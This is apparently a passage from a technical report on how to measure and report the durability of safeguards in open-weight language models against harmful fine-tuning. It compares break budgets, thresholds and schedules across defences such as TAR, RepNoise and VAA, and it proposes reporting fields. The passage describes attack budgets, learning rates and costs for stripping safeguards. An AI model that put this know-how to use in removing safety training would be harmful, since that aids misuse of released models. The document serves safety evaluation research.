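ratio = *B*(defended) / *B*(undefended)

A ratio of one means the defence adds no resistance. If both runs use the same recipe, the ratio is about the same in steps, example passes, tokens or FLOPs, which avoids many of the conversion problems described earlier. The break budgets still need a unit, because a tenfold increase from 10 steps is much less useful than one from 10,000.

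The results from Rosati and colleagues allow this calculation. The table gives the mean number of steps to 60% accuracy over three seeds, for TAR and three unlearning methods. The last column compares each model's lowest figure with the undefended model's lowest.

| Model | Rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Ratio at each model's best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
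| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 | 2.0 |
| RMU | Not reached by 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 2.3 |
| GradDiff | Not reached by 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 | 5.0 |
| TAR | Not reached by 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 | 6.6 |

The ratio for RMU is at least 5.5 at the lowest learning rate, but only 2.3 if the attacker can choose the rate. The figures in the last column may be somewhat low, because the undefended model's 10 steps seem to be the first point at which the researchers measured accuracy.

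The same experiment included a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, which reached 62% accuracy after 126 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, far fewer than the 10,000 steps over which they had reported substantial resistance. The two tests used different attacks and different definitions of success, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from a stronger attack. The filtered model also started at 41% accuracy, higher than the other protected models. Calculating its ratio would require the break budget of the matching unfiltered model, since Llama-3.1-8B is a different model.

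### Choosing the threshold and the floor

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* proposes two harm thresholds. The stricter one is the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than the undefended model after a successful attack, which the paper describes as a research goal rather than a real defence. Because the stricter threshold depends on the original model, a model that was already fairly harmful at release gets a more lenient test.

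The ratio is also undefined if the threshold is so low that the undefended model already meets it at release, because that model's break budget is then zero. This can easily happen with knowledge restriction, because an ordinary model may already know the material. Rosati and colleagues avoided the problem because their undefended model started at 48%, below the 60% target.

The capability floor needs a reference point too. Hossain and colleagues allowed a 10% loss from the attacked model's score, but a defence may have lowered that score before the attack began. If the floor is based on the undefended model's score instead, a badly damaged model can be below the floor at release and then never count as broken. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator also reports both models' capability at release.

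### When two defences swap places

Suppose an evaluator attacks an undefended model and two defended versions with the same recipe. All three stay above the capability floor, and their harmfulness scores are:

| Steps | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
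| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The break budgets depend on the threshold:

| Harm threshold | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 10 |

Defence A looks much better at a threshold of 0.3, and defence B at 0.5. A resists almost completely and then fails quickly, while B allows moderate harmfulness early but slows any further increase. The better choice depends on how dangerous a model with a score of 0.3 would be.

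These ratios are also less precise than they look. At a threshold of 0.5, the undefended model broke between 100 and 300 steps and defence A between 300 and 1,000, so the true ratio for A could be from 1 to 10. More closely spaced checkpoints would narrow that range.

Comparing the defences at a fixed number of steps would avoid choosing a threshold, but the result would be harder to interpret. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a platform for testing optimization algorithms, argue for measuring the time to a fixed target instead. At 300 steps, defence A's harmfulness is 0.15 and B's is 0.38, but that doesn't make A two and a half times as durable. "Ten times as many steps to reach 0.5" directly describes the attacker's budget.

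Researchers who compare training methods also face crossing curves. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider et al., 2023) shows two training runs of an image classifier whose error curves cross several times before ending at 24.0% and 24.4%, so which run was faster depends on the target error. Dahl and colleagues accept that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and conclude that researchers should standardize it before making comparisons. An evaluator of safeguards should likewise choose the threshold before seeing the results, and publish the whole curve so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

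### Six defences over three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues published the most extensive set of cost curves for these defences. Each of the fifteen defences they surveyed was built around a limited model of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a bounded change to the weights. Because nothing enforces the protection once training goes beyond those limits, they expected resistance to weaken as an attack continued.

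To test this, they applied six of the defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning are designed to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. CTRAP and SDD are designed to make harmful training destroy the model's general capability.

Each attack was the 3,375-step LoRA run described earlier, with three epochs over 9,000 harmful examples at an effective batch size of eight. Attacks used peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on their undefended counterparts. Each run had 21 saved checkpoints, most at about 1.5 times the step count of the previous one. At each checkpoint, an automated judge scored responses to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions measured capability. The judge therefore scored 21,000 responses per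 run.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Measuring only the final checkpoint would show almost no benefit from any of the defences in that setting. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model, so the defences often delayed the rise only modestly.

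However, a rise in harmfulness isn't necessarily a break. The smallest increase was only 0.022, which wouldn't cross most reasonable thresholds. Capability also changed in different ways, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
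| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 at the end | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine on Llama-2 is the clearest failure of the four, because the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP on Zephyr lost some capability, so whether it counts as broken depends on the capability floor. VAA on Qwen3 ended with a capability score close to random guessing on four-option questions, so the final model would be of little use to an attacker, although an earlier checkpoint might be useful.

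VAA on Zephyr, the exception mentioned earlier, stayed low in harmfulness at all three learning rates. Its capability score at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so it may have resisted the attack partly because it had less capability to misuse. The experiment can't separate this from real tamper resistance.

The study varied the length of training, but not the number of distinct examples, the dataset or the training objective. It also selected settings for four of the defences using the same capability questions it tested them on, so the questions aren't an independent test of those four. Its findings are strong evidence against treating resistance to a short attack as lasting protection, but they don't establish the least training needed to break any of the six defences.

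### Tokens on the horizontal axis

Zloczower and colleagues plotted their curves against supervised tokens, meaning the tokens in the harmful responses, counted again in each epoch. Prompts, padding and the grouping of examples into steps therefore don't affect a point's position on the axis.

The count measures exposure to training text, and the researchers caution that it doesn't measure total compute. It also depends on how each model splits text into tokens, so the same 9,000 examples end at different points on the axis for different models. Comparing a defended model with its undefended counterpart largely avoids this problem.

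Their warmup started at a learning rate of zero, so the first step processed tokens without changing the model. They still counted those tokens, and the point for the first checkpoint therefore shows the harmfulness of the released model at a budget slightly above zero.

### Early checkpoints of a long run

The left side of these curves is less reliable than the right. Zloczower and colleagues warn that the early checkpoints don't show how little training an attacker would need with a shorter schedule. The learning rate warmed up over the first 337 of 3,375 steps, and 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within that warmup. An attacker planning to stop after 33 steps would raise the learning rate much sooner. By step 33, the long run's learning rates add up to only about a tenth of the total for a complete 33-step run with the same peak, a short warmup and cosine decay to zero.

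This can also distort the ratio of break budgets. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model breaks when the summed learning rate reaches a certain level. With schedules matched to each budget, the undefended model breaks after 33 steps and the defended model after 337. On the long schedule, the undefended model would break at about step 105 and the defended model still at step 337. The measured ratio would be about 3 instead of 10, making the defence look worse than it is. In the experiments on TAR, summed learning rate predicted success poorly, so real distortions could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

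Learning-rate decay causes a similar problem later in a run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that in language-model pretraining, the best result at a given step count always came from a cosine schedule of exactly that length, so a checkpoint from the middle of a longer schedule understated what the same number of steps could achieve.

The safest solution is to run a separate attack for each budget. For the 21 checkpoints above, this would take about 10,500 steps per curve instead of 3,375. The pretraining paper describes a method that needs fewer steps. It keeps the learning rate constant in one long run and starts a short branch with a falling learning rate wherever a result is needed. If each branch makes up the last 20% of its budget, the whole curve takes about 4,800 steps. In pretraining, this method matched a well-tuned cosine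 schedule. It may work for attacks too, but *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that the best peak learning rate can depend on the planned number of tokens. If it does for attacks, one long run wouldn't be the strongest attack at every budget.

### Does doubling the budget help?

Plotting an attack's success against its length comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to make a model give a wrong answer. An attack searches for such an alteration over many iterations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the number doesn't increase it. If it does, the original attack was too short to support a claim of robustness. The paper adds that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

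That argument applies to fine-tuning. Doubling the longest attack on the filtered models would add about $184 to the rental bill, which would stop very few people who had already prepared the data and software. Carlini and colleagues make two other recommendations that apply here. Evaluators should attack a similar undefended model to check that the attack works, and extend the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds.

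A plateau, however, is harder to interpret in fine-tuning. Attacks on images usually have a separate limit on how much the image may change, so more iterations stop helping once the attack has found the best alteration within that limit. An attacker with open weights has no comparable limit on how much the weights may change. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators of unlimited attacks to report how much change the attack needed, because an unlimited attack's success rate should eventually reach 100%. A break budget similarly measures how much budget the attack needed to succeed.

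The learning-rate schedule can also create a plateau by itself. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the last 1,083 steps are almost a third of the total, but contribute only about 6% of the summed learning rate if the schedule falls to zero. A flat curve over those steps is weak evidence that the attack has reached its limit. To test this, the evaluator should start again from the released weights with a schedule twice as long, rather than resume the finished run. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that training resumed after a cosine schedule ends gives worse results than a run planned for the full length.

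Even a properly tested plateau applies only to the attack that produced it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an image defence with a reported accuracy of 48.4% under attack. Using 50 iterations lowered this to 20%, and 250 lowered it to 10%. More iterations made no difference, so the doubling test correctly showed that this attack had converged. Yet repeating the attack three times per image brought accuracy down to 7%, and applying a different attack to the remaining images reduced it to zero.

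### Noise and safeguards that nobody broke

A single resistance curve can mislead because the random seed alone can decide whether an attack on RepNoise or TAR succeeds. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed throughout, and their runs at three learning rates are different attacks rather than repeats. The overall pattern across 72 runs is more reliable than the exact shape of any one curve.

Measurement also adds noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a harmfulness score is at most about 0.016, so the 0.013 gap on Llama-3.1 could easily be zero. The standard error of the capability score is about 0.02. If a curve barely crosses the threshold at one checkpoint, the evaluator should test that checkpoint again with new prompts. A confirmed break still counts if harmfulness later falls, because the attacker can keep the earlier checkpoint.

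Averaging break budgets over seeds can hide how many runs broke the safeguard and when. Rosati and colleagues report 223 ± 248 steps for GradDiff at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. These figures fit two runs that reached the target after about 80 steps and one that hadn't reached it by 510. In that case, no run took close to 223 steps, and the average counts the unfinished run as a success at 510. It would be more informative to report that two of three runs broke the safeguard, at about 80 steps each.

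Hansen and colleagues combine successful and failed runs by assuming that the attacker starts again after each failure. This gives the same formula as stopping bad trials early, *c* + *s* × (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *c* is now the mean budget of successful runs and *s* that of failed runs. For GradDiff, the result is 80 + 0.5 × 510 = 335 steps. An attacker who gave up on each run after 100 steps would need only 130 on average, so the result depends heavily on when failed runs stop. With three seeds, *p* is very uncertain, and if no run succeeds, the formula is undefined.

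A safeguard that survives every run has no measured break budget, and an evaluator shouldn't replace the missing value with the largest tested budget or with infinity. The appropriate report depends on what happened in the test:

| Outcome | What to report |
|---|---|
| The model met the threshold and the floor | The break budget and the largest tested budget before it |
| Harmfulness never reached the threshold | "More than" the largest tested budget |
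| The model became harmful only after falling below the floor | "More than" the largest tested budget, with the capability lost |
| The defended model was below the floor at release | No break budget, because the defence had already damaged the model too much |
| The attack also failed on the undefended model | No evidence of durability, because the attack may simply be weak |

The experiments on SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, show why these outcomes need separate labels. Their tables give the number of steps until a model either passes 60% accuracy or diverges, meaning that it gets much worse at predicting ordinary text. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the tables list 10 steps for both the undefended model and a strongly protected SpecDef model. By then the undefended model had learned the material, while the SpecDef model had diverged with its accuracy still about 20%, the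 same as before the attack. A symbol marks the divergence, but a reader who copied only the step counts would conclude that the defence did nothing.

For VAA on Zephyr with a threshold of 0.3, a suitable report would be "not reached within 3,375 steps at three learning rates, with one seed each". It should also state the capability of the defended and undefended models at release. If the undefended model reached the threshold at step 225 in the same attack, the ratio of defended to undefended steps would be more than 15 for that attack. The value at 6,750 steps would remain unknown without a longer run.

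## What a comparable durability statement must specify

Two durability claims are comparable if a reader can convert their attack budgets to the same unit and check that both claims use the same definition of a broken safeguard. Each claim therefore has to state the size of the attack and the conditions under which it produced its result.

### The minimum for converting between units

Six entries are enough to calculate the usual measures of a fine-tuning run's size:

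| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model and parameter count, with active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model | Using the total for gpt-oss-120b would overstate FLOPs by a factor of about 23 |
| Weights trained: all of them, or LoRA matrices of a stated size | Treating a LoRA run as full-parameter training overstates its arithmetic by about half |
| Steps | The reader can't tell how many updates the attacker made with the data |
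| Effective batch size | "Eight per device" could mean 8 examples per step or 256 |
| Processed tokens, including repeats and padding | The same number of examples can contain eight times as much text |
| Chip type and GPU-hours | Assuming 41% utilization when the run achieved 10% understates the cost by a factor of four |

Together, these give example passes, the average length of an example, FLOPs, utilization and a cost at whatever price the reader wants to use.

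Readers can also use the entries to check for mistakes. For the attack on the filtered models, multiplying the steps, batch size and sequence length gives at most 328 million tokens. If the paper had reported 600 million, the stated batch size would probably have been per device.

FLOPs, dollars and wall-clock time are useful additions, but readers can work them out or estimate them for an ordinary fine-tuning run. Developers should still report FLOPs for an attack that uses reinforcement learning, because the number of training tokens doesn't show how much text the model generated. They should also explain how they counted any FLOPs they report and give the date of any price.

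### What the reader needs to interpret the result

These fields don't affect the conversions, but a claim without them can be badly misleading:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Kind of safeguard and kind of attack | Readers apply a result about missing knowledge to refusals |
| Data source, unique tokens, repeats and harmful share | A safeguard looks durable because the attack used the same text as the defence's training |
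| Supervised tokens | Padding makes 1.5 million supervised tokens look like 5.1 million |
| Optimizer, peak learning rate and schedule | RepNoise survived one 2,500-step attack and failed in another |
| Trials, seeds and the rule for choosing the reported run | One lucky run looks like a reliable result |
| Harm test and threshold | The ranking of two defences depends on a threshold nobody stated |
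| Capability test, floor and reference model | A ruined model counts as a successful attack, or as a durable safeguard |
| Undefended model under the same attack | A weak attack looks like a strong defence |
| Largest budget tested, and whether the safeguard broke | "Not broken after 1,000 steps" turns into "breaks at 1,000 steps" |

A durability statement that uses a harm threshold needs to name the test, because scores on different tests don't match closely. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in scores from one scorer, StrongREJECT, correlated at 0.71 with increases on a second safety test and at only 0.54 with increases on a third. A threshold of 0.5 on StrongREJECT therefore has no obvious equivalent on other tests.

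One capability test may be enough for the floor. When tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. This doesn't show how often those abilities decline while the MMLU-Pro score holds steady, so a single test could miss some damage. Having no floor is much worse. When Hossain and colleagues maximized harmfulness without one, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

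The statement should also specify how the test treats answers in the wrong format. About eight percentage points of TAR's drop on MMLU-Pro came from such answers, and an attacker may not care about the format.

The attacker's skill, working time and data costs are harder to require. Readers can't calculate them from the other fields, but few evaluators have measured them, and evaluators would probably guess if these fields were mandatory. A sentence on who carried out the attack and where the data came from is a reasonable substitute.

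Most of this takes little space. O'Brien and colleagues use a ten-line table to describe the training of the classifier that filtered their data, including the optimizer, schedule, random seed and effective batch size (64, from four per device with 16 accumulation rounds). They describe the attacks on their models in much less detail.

### The claim about filtered models, rewritten

The published claim is that the filtered models showed substantial resistance to "up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens" of hostile fine-tuning. A fuller version would be:

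> We attacked 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained on data from which we had removed biothreat-related text. Each run processed 305 million tokens of biology papers (about 153 million unique tokens, used twice) in up to 10,000 steps, with 16 sequences per step and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two runs trained all weights and two used LoRA. A full-parameter run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, counting six FLOPs per parameter per token, and about 34 H200-hours, which would cost $184 at Nebius' on-demand price in November 2026. On average over the four runs, the models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining. We did not set a harm threshold or a capability floor, so we cannot report a break budget.

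The next table shows where each part comes from. "Open" means that the paper's description of the attack doesn't include it.

| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Model and parameter count | Stated |
| Weights trained | Stated, but the size of the LoRA matrices is open |
| Data source, examples and repeats | Stated; unique tokens calculated |
| Batch size and maximum sequence length | Stated; the token total suggests that 16 is the effective batch size |
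| Steps and processed tokens | Stated |
| Supervised tokens | Open, but probably close to the processed total |
| Peak learning rate | A single learning rate stated |
| Optimizer and schedule | Open |
| FLOPs | Calculated; whether the runs recomputed activations is open |
| Hardware and time | Stated, but the 17 hours could cover one run or all four |
| Price and date | Open |
| Trials and seeds | Four runs stated; seeds and number of tuning trials open |
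| Skill and working time | Open |
| Harm threshold and capability floor | Open |
| Undefended reference | Stated: an unfiltered model under the same attack |
| Largest budget tested | Stated |

The learning-rate schedule may be the most important missing setting. In a side experiment with false biology documents, O'Brien and colleagues found that warmup stabilized training and slightly improved the attacks. They say they used it for "these attacks in particular", which suggests that the main attacks had none. Longer warmup, combined with decay, also made an attack on TAR much more reliable, so repeating the main attack with warmup would be a useful test.

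The number of tuning trials matters for a similar reason. O'Brien and colleagues write that they did their best to make the attacks strong, and that other attacks would probably recover more. But a reader can't tell how many learning rates they tried.

The tampering experiments ran on Isambard, a research computing cluster, so the price may be missing because there was no rental bill. The chip type and hours are more useful here than a hypothetical rental price.

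A durability statement also needs a date, because later attacks can make it outdated. Anyone citing the 10,000-step result should also mention the 126-step attack by Rosati and colleagues, although the two used different definitions of success.

### A claim that gives only steps

In the abstract of an earlier version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Without the rest of the paper, a reader can't convert this into any other unit:

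| Conversion | Missing information |
|---|---|
| Steps to example passes | Effective batch size |
| Steps to tokens | Effective batch size and average length |
| Steps to FLOPs | The above, plus the parameter count and the weights trained |
| Steps to GPU-hours | The above, plus chip type and utilization, or a measured time per step |
| Steps to dollars | The above, plus a price |

Filling the gaps with typical values doesn't help much, because the attacks described so far have used batch sizes from 1 to 128 and sequences of 256 to 2,048 tokens. With those ranges, 1,000 steps could process anywhere from 256,000 to 262 million tokens. If the model could have anywhere from one billion to 70 billion parameters, the FLOPs could vary by a factor of more than 70,000.

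The longest attacks described in the body of the paper took 5,000 steps at a batch size of 64, or about 82 million tokens, on a model with eight billion parameters. If they trained all the weights, they used about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A one-line version could be "5,000 steps at batch size 64 (82 million tokens, 8-billion-parameter model)". This is only a few words longer than the step count alone, and it lets readers calculate example passes and tokens. Stating whether the attack trained all the weights or used LoRA would let them calculate the FLOPs as well.

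### How units change in citation

A number's unit can also change when another paper cites it. In the 2026 version of their review, Casper and colleagues give the claims of defence papers as numbers of examples and the results of outside tests as numbers of steps, but Hossain and colleagues cite the comparison with both in steps.

At a batch size of 16, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, close to the "several hundred" in the outside tests. If both halves of the comparison were stated in steps, the defence papers would seem to have overstated durability by a factor of ten or more.

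Hossain and colleagues did not necessarily make a mistake. They cite a preprint of the review, which Casper and colleagues released on 30 September 2025, and the wording may have changed before the 2026 version. The two papers also share two authors, Stephen Casper and Kellin Pelrine.

The original defence papers don't settle whether attacker budgets should be stated in examples or steps, because some use one and some use the other. The RepNoise paper reports resistance to 10,000 examples, which took 2,500 steps at a batch size of four, while the earlier TAR paper reports resistance to thousands of steps. A summary of the field in either unit will therefore be wrong for some papers unless its writer converts each result separately.

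Units can shift even within one paper. O'Brien and colleagues write in their abstract that existing post-training methods struggle to resist more than "a few dozen steps", in the introduction that attackers can undo existing techniques within several hundred steps or fewer, and in the related work section that the best methods resist only "dozens or hundreds of examples". At a batch size of 16, 300 steps are 4,800 examples, so quoting the introduction instead of the related work section could make the same defences seem over ten times as durable.

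A citation can avoid most of these problems by keeping the original unit, stating the effective batch size and identifying the version of the paper. If the batch size is missing, it's better to leave the number unconverted than to guess.

### Which unit for which purpose

The best unit depends on what the reader wants to do with the claim:

| Purpose | Units to report |
|---|---|
| Repeating an attack | Unique and processed tokens, with all the settings |
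| Comparing attacks on models of different sizes | FLOPs and the counting rule, with tokens alongside |
| Deciding whether to release a model | Dollars with a date, GPU-hours, working hours by skill level and the cost of data |
| Comparing versions of one defence under a fixed recipe | Steps, or the ratio of break budgets |

A token count measures the training data regardless of how the software splits it into batches, but repeating an attack also requires the training settings. FLOPs account for differences in model size, but a durability statement should still include the token count, because an attacker who is short of text is limited more by data than by compute.

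A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider who could afford an attack and what else they could do with the money. Dollars and hours are more useful for this than FLOPs, provided the developer separates the first attacker, who pays for failed trials, from later ones, who can copy the settings. But dollars and hours are also the least stable units, because chip prices and AI agents change from month to month. The developer should therefore recalculate the cost from the GPU-hours and working hours rather than rely on the dollar figure in an old paper.

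### The case for one headline number

Abstracts, model cards and news stories usually have room for one number. If researchers don't choose it, someone else will, and a single score also makes it easy to rank defences. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose such a score, the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety at step *t* as one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. In every attack, they train all the weights for 500 steps and test the model every 100 steps. They use the AdamW optimizer, a batch size of eight, a context length of 2,048 tokens and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

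The score rates a safeguard that lasts 400 steps above one that lasts 50, even if both end at the same level. Multiplying safety by capability also prevents a model from scoring well just because it has become useless. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the scores stayed stable when they varied the attack settings.

But the TRI combines how good a model is with how much an attack changes it. If an attack has no effect on a model with a safety score of 0.5 and a capability score of 0.7, the product of the two scores stays at 0.35. Another model's product could start at 0.45 and fall to 0.25 halfway through, which also averages 0.35, although its safeguard may have collapsed. The stability across attack settings could partly come from the model's starting level, which contributes to the score whatever the attack does.

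The rankings show the same problem. Phi-3-Mini, which has no added tamper defence, came first out of eleven models with 0.358. Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations during training, and the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. The 0.005 gap between them is too small to mean much, because each test used only 100 questions, so a single accuracy score has a standard error of up to 0.05. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the undefended model was Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3.

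TAR came last, with an average safety score of 0.917 and an average capability score of 0.144. The safety score implies about 8% accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25%. The model presumably often failed to give a valid answer, so quoting only its safety score would make a broken model look safe.

Even the TRI's unit is unclear. An integral over 500 steps should give Phi-3-Mini a score of about 179, so the published values must be averages over the run. The fixed number of steps caps the tokens at 8.2 million but doesn't fix the compute. The same attack takes about 13 times as many FLOPs on a model with 8 billion parameters as on the smallest model tested, which has 0.6 billion.

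A headline durability claim needs a full sentence, because a single number, whatever its unit, can't include the outcome, the capability lost and the strength of the attack. For one of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, the sentence could be: "VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 for 27,000 harmful example passes at three learning rates, but had already cut its capability score from 0.66 to 0.43." This is short enough for an abstract and much harder to misread than "resists 3,375 steps".

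### Reporting standards proposed in 2025 and 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had no standard procedures for tampering evaluations, and that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models didn't include any. Several recent proposals cover parts of the list above.

TamperBench comes closest to a reporting template. Its software requires users to declare every attack setting, and its protocol fixes the harm test, the capability test and the 10% limit on lost capability. It also includes undefended models and a search over settings. But its main result is the highest harmfulness an attacker can reach within the search, so it doesn't give a break budget. Adding the smallest successful budget from each search, in steps and tokens, would supply much of what is missing.

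TamperTest specifies a complete attack recipe, which makes its results easy to repeat. It doesn't set a harm threshold or tune the attack for each model, so a defence could score well because the recipe happens to work poorly against it.

Other proposals concern whether developers evaluate or protect their models at all. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose four evaluation practices for open-weight models. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one followed all four practices and most followed none. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares AI companies, notes that the released weights of Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 1 and Google's Gemma models have no tamper-resistant safeguards. A "no" is enough for such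 models, but if a company claims to have a tamper-resistant safeguard, its entry needs to state the attacker budget the safeguard withstands, since almost any safeguard resists some amount of tampering.

A serious objection to detailed reporting is that a complete recipe for a successful attack helps attackers. The six fields in the minimum set pose little risk of this because they describe the attack's size and reveal almost nothing about the data or how to tune the run. The learning rate, schedule and data source are more sensitive, especially for a model that is already public.

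Developers could publish the minimum set and show the sensitive settings only to outside reviewers. Before OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss, it gave an early draft containing the fine-tuning method and preliminary results to reviewers including METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The published study, by Wallace and colleagues, still omits the batch size and number of steps.
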